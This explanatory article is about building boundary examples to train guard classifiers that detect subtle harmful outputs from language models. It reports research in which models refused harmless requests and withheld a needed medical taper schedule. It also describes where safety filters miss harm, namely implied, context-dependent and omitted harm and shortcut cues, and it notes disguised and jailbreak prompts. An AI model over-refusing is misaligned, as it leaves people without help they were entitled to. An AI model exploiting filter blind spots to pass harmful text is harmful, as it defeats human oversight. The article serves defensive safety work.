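# Synthetic boundary examples for training classifiers of subtle harmful model outputs

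## What is a boundary example, and why is subtle harm hard to detect?

A boundary example is a text close to the line between what a safety filter should block and what it should let through. Developers write these texts or generate them with a language model, then train the filter on them. They hope the filter will learn where the line is, and not just which words are common in text it should block. The filters discussed here screen what language models write. They catch blatant harm fairly reliably but do worse on subtle harm, which is implied, indirect or dependent on context and contains few openly harmful words.

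An output classifier is a model that takes a language model's output, usually with the prompt, and estimates how likely the output is to be harmful under a policy. The policy, sometimes called a constitution, is the set of written rules defining what counts as harmful. Many output classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts, outputs or both as safe or unsafe.

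### From text to verdict

The classifier's estimate is a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the system treats every output that scores at or above it as harmful. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026), a paper on training language models to work well with such filters, defines the rule as φ(y) = 1 if t(y) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise, where t(y) is the score of output y and τ is the threshold. When φ(y) = 1, the user sees a refusal instead of the output. The paper sets τ to 0.5, so the system would show the user an output scoring 0.49 but block one scoring 0.51.

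Some classifiers score the text while the language model is still writing it. HaloGuard 2.0 (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). It stops the output when one score reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. A single threshold would stop the output on stray spikes, and a rule that required a long run of high scores would miss harmful answers only a few words long.

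A classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful examples it misses, and its recall is the share it catches. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless examples it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harm but also flags more harmless text. On six English test sets totaling 12,347 outputs, HaloGuard 2.0 missed an average of 19.5% of harmful outputs and flagged an average of 14.3% of harmless ones. These rates varied widely between test sets, even with the same decision rule. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 30.1% of harmful outputs and flagged 4.9% of harmless ones on WildGuardTest, but missed 7.9% and flagged 27.0% on Aegis 2.0.

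Most traffic is harmless, so operators tend to insist on a low false positive rate and accept the resulting recall, which can be very low. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a small guard model that labels text directly with one that writes out its reasoning first. Both judge prompts as well as outputs, and their average F1 scores were nearly the same. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful.) At a 1% false positive rate, however, the direct-labeling model caught 44.8% of harmful texts and the reasoning model caught 10.1%.

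A classifier's errors depend on more than its threshold. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested moderation tools on medical prompts, not outputs. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of the harmful prompts with almost no false alarms. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, guard models from Meta and Google, each blocked more than 98%, but Llama Guard flagged 6.4% of the benign clinical questions and ShieldGemma 1.3%. Moving a threshold only trades missed harm against false alarms. ShieldGemma had similar recall to Llama Guard with a fifth of the false alarms because it was better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones, at least on this material.

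### Prompts are a different task

Many published results concern prompts and do not carry over to outputs. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but a reply that declines, or that explains how investigators examine a fire, is safe. Lenin and colleagues describe the reverse case, a benign question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts into dangerous instructions after several paragraphs. They therefore label each output by its own content, never by its prompt. Na likewise separately labels whether the request is harmful, whether the model complied, and whether the reply is harmful.

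Outputs also seem harder to classify than prompts. On WildGuardTest, the 0.8-billion-parameter prompt guard from Lenin's group reaches an F1 of 95.9, while the group's output classifier of the same size reaches 71.9. These are different models built for different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive.

A more direct finding comes from matched pairs, in which a harmful text and a harmless one are alike in topic and wording. Lenin and colleagues built 332 pairs in which both outputs answered the same prompt, and tested an early version of their classifier on them. It flagged the harmful output and passed the harmless one in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and never flagged the harmless output alone. If the classifier were judging the outputs and making some errors, it should have gotten a few pairs backwards, so it was probably relying on the prompt they shared.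 The training data made this easy to learn. Nearly 98% of its harmful outputs were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well without using the rest of the output.

### Two boundaries and three cases

"Close to the line" can refer to either of two boundaries. The classifier's boundary is the set of texts whose score equals the threshold, where a small change in wording flips the classification. The policy boundary is the line between harmful and harmless text that careful people would draw when applying the policy. The two would coincide for a perfect classifier, but they differ for real ones. Three mild examples, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5, show how.

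A photographer asks a model for help with a surprise party, and it replies, "Kill the lights, wait until she walks in, then shoot." A careful reader would immediately see that this is harmless and far from the policy's boundary. A classifier might well score it 0.52, close to its own decision boundary, because its training data included the same words in violent text. Lenin and colleagues list both "kill the lights" and the photographer's "shoot" among the phrases that set off false alarms.

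A yoga teacher asks a model for an advertisement and mentions that half the places are still free. The model writes that places are going fast. If the policy forbids deceiving consumers, careful readers would disagree about whether this is ordinary sales talk or a small lie. The example is therefore on the policy boundary, even though the classifier gives it a confidently low score of 0.03.

The last case is the confident miss, a harmful example that the classifier scores as clearly safe. Suppose a user asks what to do with three months' emergency savings, and the model recommends putting all of it into one company's shares because they have risen for five years in a row. If the policy covers damaging financial advice, careful readers will agree that this response breaks it, yet the classifier gives it a harm score of 0.02. The example is close to neither the policy's boundary nor the classifier's.

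A text can lie near both the classifier's boundary and the policy boundary, such as an account of how a common email scam works that gives slightly more detail than a wary reader needs. Here, "boundary example" means a text near either boundary, with the specific boundary named where the difference matters. The difference affects how examples can be found. A program can find examples near the classifier's boundary from their scores, but finding examples near the policy boundary requires a person or model that can apply the policy. A search for uncertain scores will never find harmful text that the classifier confidently labels harmless.

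Uncertain scores are rare in any case. When Ball and Haupt ran outputs from four language models through Llama Guard 2, between 80% and 93% of the replies to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, as did at least 99% of the replies to ordinary requests. They prove that a filtered system performs worst, on average, when scores are at the threshold, provided that the threshold is well set and harm becomes more likely as the score rises. They therefore argue for training the language model to avoid scores near the threshold, using a reward of |t − 0.5|, where t is the score. But the theorem is about averages, and individual harmful outputs can still have very low scores. The savings advice above, which scored 0.02, would receive a reward of 0.48 out of a possible 0.5.

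The policy boundary is itself unclear. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) used a French test set of user messages in which the native-speaking annotators had labelled 55% of the officially harmless look-alikes as hateful. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by one of their models and attributed 18.1% of them at least partly to disagreement about the policy, so any example near this boundary raises the question of who decides its label.

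### The forms of subtle harm

*AERIC* (2026), a paper on detecting implicit harm in dialogue, describes replies that stay polite, supportive or locally reasonable while drifting towards harm such as unsafe medical guidance. Such harm takes several forms, which are hard to detect for different reasons.

**Implication** conveys something harmful without stating it. The best measurements concern user messages, not model outputs. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on hateful statements that contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and on harmless messages that resembled hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to reject it. Among the English cases, a keyword list missed 60.7% of the implied hate. PolyGuard, a much larger guard model, missed only 0.7% but also flagged 60.7% of the harmless messages. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3Guard family missed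 8.6% and flagged 26.2%. Neither guard was being used for its intended job of judging requests to a chatbot. Even so, the results are a reason to distrust any miss rate reported without a false positive rate on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. *GLiGuard* (2026), which tests a small guard model on prompts, also traces some of the model's misses to indirect phrasing without harm keywords.

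The same words can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a message asking a child to keep some chats from their mother. This is a warning sign of grooming if the sender is an unknown adult, but harmless if the sender is an older sibling planning a surprise present. No amount of training would let a classifier distinguish these cases from the message alone. For model outputs, the missing context is often the prompt. For example, "Sure, here is the recipe" could be a reply to a harmless request or a harmful one.

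*AERIC* tested output classifiers on DiaSafety, a set of dialogue replies whose safety often depends on what came before. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The open guard models ShieldGemma and WildGuard scored 0.49 and 0.69, although both received the prompt. Evidently, a classifier that is given the context won't necessarily use it.

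A reply can do harm by leaving something out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate thousands of possible actions in 100 real consultation cases. They counted both recommending an inappropriate action (commission) and failing to recommend an appropriate one (omission) as errors. The worst system they tested showed potential for severe harm in 24.6% of cases. Across systems, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

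Every sentence in such a reply can be correct, which already makes the harm hard for a classifier to detect. The classifier's policy may also not count the harm. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) describes a patient who has ten days of a sedative left, has no doctor willing to prescribe more, and asks how to come off it safely. The model warned against stopping suddenly and suggested where to seek a prescription, but refused to give a schedule, though it gave one when a psychiatrist asked. Across the benchmark, a language model following a physician's protocol found harm by omission in 551 replies. A second model, using a simpler rubric, gave 477 of them a score of zero for omission. Two physicians using the simpler rubric agreed with the second model about as well as they agreed with each other, and Gringras concludes that the rubric causes the harm to be missed. He wrote the scenarios to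 set caution against usefulness, so the proportion is weak evidence about everyday conversations. The problem is still a general one. HaloGuard's policy, for instance, counts every plain refusal as safe, so a classifier that follows it will also pass harmful refusals.

Some replies give **plausible but damaging advice** in fluent, confident prose, and sometimes only a specialist would notice the harm. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects replies on finance, medicine and law in which technical terms obscure the risk. One reply explains how to make a "risk-free" profit by placing bets with several bookmakers. The paper labels it harmful because many betting platforms forbid the practice or the methods it relies on. One could dispute that label, since subtly harmful replies often fall near the policy boundary. On the replies in the paper's test set, OpenAI's moderation service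 had an F1 of 0.6 out of 100, ShieldGemma 9.3 and WildGuard 77.4, against 92.7 for the paper's own guard model. The specialist examples in that model's training data explain little of its lead on replies, since it still scored 92.0 without them.

At other times, classifiers miss advice that any layperson would call poor. On a set of harmful and harmless personal advice, *AERIC* reports an AUROC of 0.68 for WildGuard and 0.37 for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma did worse than guessing because it usually scored the harmful advice as safer than the harmless advice, so lowering its threshold would mostly flag good advice before bad. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a newer guard that scores text as it appears, reached 0.82, so the weakness varies a lot between classifiers.

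### What an average conceals

Subtle harm is also rare, so it is easy to overlook in the statistics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 800 are blatantly harmful and 200 are subtly harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the blatant cases and 40% of the subtle ones, and flags 0.5% of the harmless outputs.

| Kind of output | Number | Flagged | Let through |
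|---|---|---|---|
| Blatantly harmful | 800 | 792 | 8 |
| Subtly harmful | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 4,995 | 994,005 |

Overall recall is 872 out of 1,000, or 87.2%, but the classifier misses 120 of the 200 subtle cases, which make up all but 8 of its 128 misses. Overall recall would still be 79.2% if it caught no subtle cases at all, so recall on the subtle cases has to be measured separately to detect the problem.

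The harmless row matters as much. Only 872 of the classifier's 5,867 flags are correct, about 15%, even though it wrongly flags just one harmless output in 200. If the operator lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 70% of the subtle cases, and the false positive rate rises to 2%, the classifier stops 60 more harmful outputs but blocks 14,985 more harmless ones, roughly 250 for each extra catch. Few operators would accept that trade. Training on boundary examples is attractive because it might raise the 40% catch rate for subtle cases without changing the 0.5% false positive rate.

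Test results don't apply directly to such traffic. At HaloGuard 2.0's pooled error rates, the same million outputs would produce about 143,000 false alarms. The real number would very likely be far smaller, because harmless outputs on alarming topics make up a much larger share of test sets than of ordinary traffic.

### Generated and elicited examples

One way for a developer to make synthetic examples is to describe the text wanted and have a model write it. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of models trained on bad advice, contains instructions of this kind. They ask for medical advice that is plainly bad but sounds competent and calm, with no disclaimers or irony. The harm should come from what the advice recommends in some items and from what it leaves out in others.

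Elicitation means getting a model to answer a prompt with a kind of output it seldom produces by itself. Choi and colleagues used both methods. They had GPT-4o generate harmful prompts around technical terms, then collected harmful replies from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 2023 model, because older models comply with such requests more readily than current ones. Lenin and colleagues used a pool of models, some with weakened safety training to supply harmful answers and others with intact safety training to supply refusals and partial answers.

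A generated example comes with an intended label, but the model may not have produced what was requested. Choi and colleagues discarded items whose final label contradicted the one requested. An elicited example is more like a real answer, but its label is unknown until someone reads it, because a model pressured to misbehave will often refuse, hedge or comply only in part.

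## Why should examples near the boundary teach a classifier more?

There are two main arguments for training on boundary examples. The first is that labels are most informative where the classifier is uncertain, so a developer who can label only a limited number of examples should choose those. The second is that pairs of similar texts with opposite labels keep a classifier from relying on words that often appear in harmful text but don't make it harmful. Both arguments predate today's guard models, and much of the evidence for them comes from simpler tasks, such as classifying film reviews.

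### Halving the interval

The argument about labels comes from active learning, the study of which examples are worth labeling. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes the field's most common method, uncertainty sampling. A developer trains a classifier on a few random labeled examples and runs it on a large unlabeled pool. A person labels the example whose score is closest to 0.5, and the developer retrains the classifier and repeats the process. When Settles used this method to separate posts about baseball from posts about hockey, 30 labels chosen this way gave 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for 30 chosen at random.

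In the simplest case, each output has a score from 0 to 1 for how much dangerous detail it gives, and the policy forbids everything above some unknown cut-off. The developer wants to find that cut-off to within 1/1000.

When the developer labels randomly chosen examples, only the highest one labeled harmless and the lowest one labeled harmful locate the cut-off, which lies between them. Neighboring examples in a random sample of n are about 1/n apart, so the developer needs on the order of 1,000 labels. Most of these labels add nothing. Once the developer knows that the cut-off lies between 0.60 and 0.62, 98 of every 100 random examples fall outside that gap.

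Choosing which examples to label takes far fewer labels. The developer first labels an example at 0.5. If it is harmless, the cut-off must be higher, so the next example is at 0.75, and so on. Each label halves the interval, so ten labels are enough to narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the general comparison: for an allowed error of ε, about 1/ε random labels against log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. An error of one in a million would take a million random labels or 20 chosen ones.

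A similar calculation works for classifiers with graded scores. In logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability p, the information an example gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an example scored 0.5, which is on the boundary, and about 0.02 for one scored 0.02, so the boundary example gives about 13 times as much information. Mussmann and Liang (2018) used this in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* to derive how many labels uncertainty sampling saves. Under their assumptions, random sampling needs between 1/(4e) and 1/(2e) times as many labels, where e is the error rate that remains after unlimited training. That is five to ten times as many when the final error is 5%, and at most twice as many when it is 25%. Savings on 21 real datasets followed the same pattern, and were at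 least threefold where the final error was below 10%. Classifiers for subtle harm probably have a high final error, which is where uncertainty sampling saves the fewest labels.

Larger reductions in training data are possible in content moderation. An active learning method that Google developed for classifying unsafe advertisements cut the data needed by orders of magnitude (Krause and Chang, 2025, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*). The method also depends on unusually careful labels, so better selection may not account for the whole reduction.

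### When the labels are wrong

Bisection depends on every label being right, because a single wrong one makes it discard the half of the interval that contains the cut-off. If labels are wrong 40% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Information theory gives the price of a search that can recover from mistakes. A label that is wrong with probability p carries 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Picking one of 1,000 small intervals takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), the best possible search needs about log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) labels to find one position among n. For n = 1,000, that gives:

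| Share of labels that are wrong | Bits per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 340 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | 1,400 |
| 49% | 0.00029 | 35,000 |

Random labelling also needs more labels as noise increases, roughly 25,000 at a 40% error rate, so a careful search keeps most of its advantage in this toy case. But the search also needs far more labels than it would without noise. Careful people disagree at the policy boundary, so the closer the search comes to it, the more its labels resemble the noisy ones in the bottom rows. If labels were perfect except in the tenth of the line around the cut-off, where 40% were wrong, the search would still need about 230 labels, down from 340, and would use nearly all of them in the last few halvings.

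An obvious remedy, which *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyzes, is to ask each question many times and take the majority answer. At a 40% error rate, a 95% chance of getting all ten halvings right requires about 160 answers per halving, or 1,600 in all. This works only if the errors are independent. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, point out that repetition doesn't help with persistent errors, where the same question always gets the same wrong answer. A badly worded policy could easily produce these, since if ten annotators misread a rule in the same way, their majority answer will be wrong too.

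### No midpoint between two texts

Bisection also needs an example at exactly the right place. If the pool has none, a program can make one, which is called query synthesis. In early tests by Baum and Lang, the labels came from artificial neural networks, which give a definite answer for any input. In 1992 the same two researchers used human labelers instead and tried to train a network to recognize handwritten digits. According to Angluin and colleagues, the program would typically present a blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People labeled these images so inconsistently that the attempt failed. Angluin and colleagues add that psychologists have found people unreliable about the exact boundaries of concepts in general.

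Query synthesis works better when a measurement supplies the label. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own yeast experiments, at a hundredth of the materials cost of random ones. No such instrument can label text for a harmful-text filter. Language models do remove part of the 1992 problem, because they can write a fluent text that lies between a harmful one and a harmless one, whereas blending two images produces a smear. But a fluent text can still be hard to label. Careful people would disagree about how to label the yoga advertisement with its "places are going fast".

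Bisection is harder with text because outputs differ in topic, tone, detail and context, not along a single line. Knowing how much chemical detail is too much doesn't help a developer decide when financial advice becomes reckless, so each needs its own search. A search can begin only once the developer has a harmful example and a harmless one to search between. In the previous section's invented traffic, one output in 5,000 was subtly harmful, so a developer labeling at random would read about 5,000 outputs before finding the first. In theory, active learning isn't guaranteed to need fewer labels than random sampling. Settles reports that for linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a flat surface in many dimensions, it can in the worst case need on the order of 1/ε labels, the same as random sampling.

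### The misses that uncertainty sampling skips

Uncertainty sampling looks near the classifier's boundary, so it passes over confident misses. Dasgupta has an example with four groups of points on a line, which carries over easily to harm. Suppose the line orders outputs by how alarming they sound:

- The mildest 45% are harmless.
- The next 5% sound mild but are harmful.
- The next 5% are mixed, with the milder half harmless and the rest harmful.
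- The most alarming 45% are harmful.

The classifier is a single cut-off. A small random sample may well come entirely from the two large groups, in which case the first cut-off lands between them, in the mixed group. The most uncertain examples are then also in the mixed group, so every later query comes from there. The classifier ends up splitting that group perfectly but missing all the harmful outputs that sound mild, which gives it an error rate of 5%. A cut-off just below the mild-sounding group would have an error rate of only 2.5%, but no number of further queries would lead to it.

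The classifier would learn a lot from these misses if someone found them. When logistic regression trains on an example, the size of the correction is proportional to |y − p|, where p is the classifier's score and y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The advice to put all one's emergency savings into one company's shares is harmful but scored 0.02, so the correction is 0.98, almost twice the 0.5 from an example on the classifier's boundary. But y is unknown when a program chooses which examples to label. One selection method that Settles describes averages the correction over both possible labels, using the classifier's own probabilities. For the savings advice, that average is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.04, so the program would leave it unlabeled. Examples near the classifier's boundary are the best to label only if the scores are already roughly right.

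Dasgupta's remedy is to keep track of every classifier that fits the labels so far and query any example on which two of them disagree. At the start, any cut-off between the two large groups fits, so the method also queries outputs from the mild-sounding group. With neural networks, far too many classifiers fit the labels to track them all. Developers can approximate them with a committee of several models, but models trained on the same data may well misjudge the same outputs. Labeling some outputs at random is simpler. In the example, 100 random labels would include about five from the mild-sounding group, but they would have only a 2% chance of including a type of output that occurs once in 5,000.

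Choosing examples by uncertainty skews the training set in other ways too. Settles notes that a classifier can be uncertain about a text just because the text is odd, and labeling it then teaches the classifier little about ordinary texts. The selected examples also suit the model that selected them and may be less useful for training the model that replaces it. In most published comparisons, active learning works better than labeling random examples, but Settles lists several exceptions and suspects that failures are less likely to be published.

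### Matched pairs and shortcuts

The second argument is about what a classifier learns from its examples, and it would hold even if labels were free. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. For example, an image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may fail to recognize one on a beach. In the paper's demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the image. Position and shape predicted the label equally well in the training images, so nothing in the data favored the intended rule of using shape. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because large datasets usually contain the same regularities.

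Suppose the word "poison" appears in 100 harmful training outputs and in no harmless ones. One of the harmful outputs explains how to hide rat poison in food for a neighbor's dog. A classifier that relies on the word alone gets all 100 right, but it also flags advice on storing rat poison where the neighbor's dog can't reach it. The developer adds that advice to the training set, labeled harmless, and writes similar harmless versions of the other outputs. With 25 harmless versions, 80% of the outputs containing "poison" are harmful. With 100, half of them are. If the rest of the training set is also half harmful, the word no longer predicts anything by itself, and the classifier has to use the rest of the text.

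Guard models take shortcuts like this. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined replies to harmful prompts in the training data for guards that judge outputs, and found that phrases typical of a refusal appeared almost exclusively in replies labeled harmless. Guards from all six families tested had learned to some extent to treat such phrases as a sign of safety, whatever else the reply contained. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) found a related problem in how a model refuses prompts, rather than in how a classifier judges replies. A reasoning model with standard safety training refused 98.67% of 150 harmful prompts, but also 94.67% of harmless versions that kept the same sensitive words.

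The twins help find shortcuts as well as remove them. *UNMASK* (2026) tests whether a classifier relies on a cue by checking whether it makes unusually many errors on texts that contain the cue but have the opposite label. Testing the cue "poison", for example, requires harmless texts that contain the word.

### Rewriting film reviews

The best-known early experiment on training with such pairs is in Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They took 2,500 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and paid crowd workers to reverse the opinion in each while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One edit turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. A revision took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65.

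The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers on original and revised test reviews. The SVM is a simple model that uses word frequencies, and BERT is a neural language model from 2018.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

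The last two rows are the fair comparison, since they use the same number of reviews. Replacing half the originals with revisions lowered each model's score on original reviews by less than two points, but raised the SVM's score on revised reviews by 33 points and BERT's by 9. The experiment shows that the revisions helped by removing misleading associations between words and labels. Linear models trained on the originals had treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Workers had no reason to edit those words when they reversed a review's opinion, so in the revisions "horror" was associated with good reviews and "romantic" with bad ones. In the combined data each word appeared about equally often under both labels and no longer predicted the opinion.

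The revised test reviews came from the same pool of workers under the same instructions, which inflates the scores of models trained on revisions. BERT could tell an original from a revision 77.3% of the time, so it may have learned something about the workers' style. Reviews and posts from other sources are a better test. On these, BERT trained on pairs beat BERT trained on the same number of originals by 5.1 points for Amazon reviews, 3.6 for Twitter posts and 4.1 for Yelp reviews. These gains are worthwhile, but about half as large as the gain on revised reviews.

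A second task in the same paper resembles judging an output together with its prompt. The classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence got 69% right on the standard test because the wording revealed the answer. Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite one sentence in each pair so that the unchanged sentence appeared with different labels. On pairs with a rewritten first sentence, BERT scored 44.6% when trained on 8,300 original pairs and 64.6% when trained on a same-sized mixture of original and rewritten pairs. Training on the mixture lowered its accuracy on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. Similarly, a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt would give contradictory labels to a classifier that judged by the prompt alone, as the early classifier that Lenin and colleagues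 tested seems to have done.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used similar edits for testing instead of training. For ten datasets, researchers who knew the task well made small changes to test examples, usually so that the correct answer changed. Strong models did worse on the edited examples in every dataset. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2% on film reviews and from 86.1% to 71.1% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Contrast consistency, which is how often a model got an original and all of its edited versions right, was 77.8% for the film reviews and 59.0% for the yes-or-no questions. The 13.9% of pairs that the early classifier from Lenin's group got fully right is the same kind of measure. A low score shows that a model's boundary is in the wrong place, but a high score doesn't prove that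 the boundary is right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

The edited examples were not much harder for people to label. Researchers who had not written them scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, although on one reading task the drop was 6.8 points. This gives edited examples a great advantage over the blurs between a 5 and a 7. A small edit separates the two texts in a matched pair and crosses the policy boundary, yet each text can be clear enough for people to agree on its label. The two pieces of advice about rat poison differ by a few words, but no careful reader would confuse them. The developer therefore gets examples close to the boundary without paying for labels that are little better than random guesses.

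Gardner and colleagues also kept models out of the editing, so as not to tailor the examples to one model's failures. Because the writer never looks at a classifier's score, the pairs can include examples that the classifier gets confidently wrong, which uncertainty sampling would skip. But the writer has to think of the harm first, and a harmless twin discourages a shortcut only if it contains the cue the shortcut relies on. If every harmless twin about poison has a cautious tone, the classifier can learn to detect the tone instead of the harm. To leave fewer gaps, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs every harmful subcategory in its policy with a harmless counterpart. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, criticize very small edits as simplistic. They had a language model rewrite film reviews more freely, and in some settings the looser versions trained better classifiers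 than the hand-edited ones.

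## How are boundary examples written from a policy?

A developer can write boundary examples before there is a classifier to test. The policy defines what counts as harmful, so the developer can work through it topic by topic, writing harmful texts and harmless ones that resemble them. To write these matched pairs, the developer has to think of each harm first, and a detailed policy provides a checklist of harms.

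*HaloGuard 1.0*, a guard model released in July 2026 by Astroware AI, where Lenin and colleagues work, is a well-documented case. It follows Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were trained on data generated from written rules, but anyone can download HaloGuard. HaloGuard 1.0 classifies only prompts. The later output classifier, HaloGuard 2.0, uses the same policy and an adapted version of the method.

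### Dividing the policy

Astroware's policy has 46 files, of which 29 cover kinds of harm, such as fraud or violence, and 17 cover harmless subjects, such as cooking, programming and grammar. The files divide into 490 categories and then 2,940 subcategories, and the developers generate examples for one subcategory at a time. Users of the finished guard see only a verdict of safe or unsafe and a broad category.

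Dividing the policy this finely makes the examples more varied. A language model asked for harmful prompts about violence tends to return the same few typical requests, while many narrow instructions force it to produce a wider range. Narrow subcategories also make it easier to write harmless counterparts. Choosing what to start a fire with, for example, has several, including lighting a campfire, while "violence" has no obvious one. The drawbacks are that some subcategories end up with few examples, and that the boundary between harmful and harmless may be inconsistent between neighboring subcategories.

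Each file also has a risk tier, which determines how broad the harmless category is. Chemical weapons are in the "critical" tier, with few similar but harmless cases. Fraud is "moderate", with many. Hate speech is "sensitive" because its meaning depends heavily on context and false alarms are common.

### Surface cues and confusion lists

One subcategory in the violence file covers the choice of flammable substances for arson. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists surface cues and benign confusions for it. The surface cues are words that harmful prompts share with legitimate ones: "accelerant", "flammable liquid", "pour pattern" and "ignition point". The benign confusions are the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to mistake for arson: analyzing a fire investigation report, detecting accelerants in a forensic laboratory, lighting a campfire and teaching fire science.

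The generator takes a harmless topic from the confusion list and keeps the vocabulary given in the cues. In an invented example, the harmful prompt might be from a user asking which accelerant to use on a neighbor's shed. In the matching harmless prompt, the user might ask which accelerants investigators usually find after shed fires.

The violence file also has harmless subcategories. One covers business idioms, with the cues "kill it", "crush the competition" and "killer feature". Without examples of these idioms, a guard might block a request for a slogan about a phone's killer feature.

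A third part of each entry lists the forms the prompts should take. The arson entry has three ways of asking (directly, through role play or as a hypothetical), three levels of detail and three formats, which makes 27 combinations. The entry for business idioms allows only direct requests for an overview, in two formats, so it has only 2 combinations. This difference could create a new shortcut, because if most role-play prompts about violence are harmful, the guard can learn to treat role play itself as a sign of harm. Astroware partly offsets this with a harmless category of prompts that use role play or claim authority for innocent purposes.

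### Writing both halves at once

Generated prompts tend to be grammatical, explicit and alike in style, so a guard trained on them may do badly on real users' messages. Astroware addresses this with style anchoring, which gives the generator an existing prompt on a related topic and has it copy that prompt's length, tone and everyday vocabulary. If the anchor is a short, misspelled question, both prompts about accelerants should be short and carelessly written too. The anchors come from publicly available safety datasets and real conversations. The largest source is WildGuard, with 49,550 records.

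The generator writes the harmful prompt and its harmless twin in a single call, so that they share a style. If the harmful prompts came from a collection of jailbreaks and the harmless ones from textbook questions, the guard could tell them apart by style without learning anything about harm. Language models also tend to exceed the requested length, so developers ask for shorter prompts than they want.

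For each harmful subcategory, the developers also write a harmless mirror, which keeps the topic but takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensics. In each mirror, they name four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or similar references, and instruct the generator to leave out operational detail. About 3% of these references were wrong at first, and a check against search results caught them. The dataset build fails if any harmful subcategory lacks a mirror.

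This covers the whole policy, but it gives the harmless examples a scholarly tone. People ask harmless questions about fire without any research purpose, and an arsonist can claim to be doing research. The confusion lists supply some everyday uses, such as campfires, and Astroware adds false research pretexts to harmful prompts. It is hard to tell from the published results whether that is enough.

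Most of the data is unpaired. Astroware counts 231,231 paired records among at least 623,336 in the pool from which it compiled the dataset, so at most 37% of the records in that pool are paired.

### Disguises and translations

Users who want harmful help often disguise the request. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore includes prompts wrapped in stories, role play or claims of authority, and others with unusual encodings, spacing or formatting. The developers apply the same disguises to harmful and harmless prompts, so the disguise doesn't reveal the label.

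Harmful and harmless examples need the same treatment, including translation. The developers first translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers then translated both halves of each pair into 46 languages.

### Filtering and splitting

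A harmless twin that drifts into usable instructions trains the guard to classify harmful content as safe. If the twin is too general, it is far from the boundary and the guard learns little from it. Astroware uses a language model to check each record against the policy and rewrite those that have drifted.

A model asked to write or translate a harmful prompt may also refuse, leaving its refusal in the dataset as if it were a user's request. A keyword filter for English refusals missed one in Swahili, so the developers replaced it with a filter that measures how close a text's meaning is to 16 standard refusals. Genuine prompts scored between 0.40 and 0.61 and refusals between 0.85 and 0.95, so a cut-off of 0.72 separated them.

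Filters can also discard good data. In a trial with Amharic, a model that checked whether translations had kept their harmful intent rejected 29 out of 30, although manual review found them accurate. The developers turned that check off for Amharic and several other African languages.

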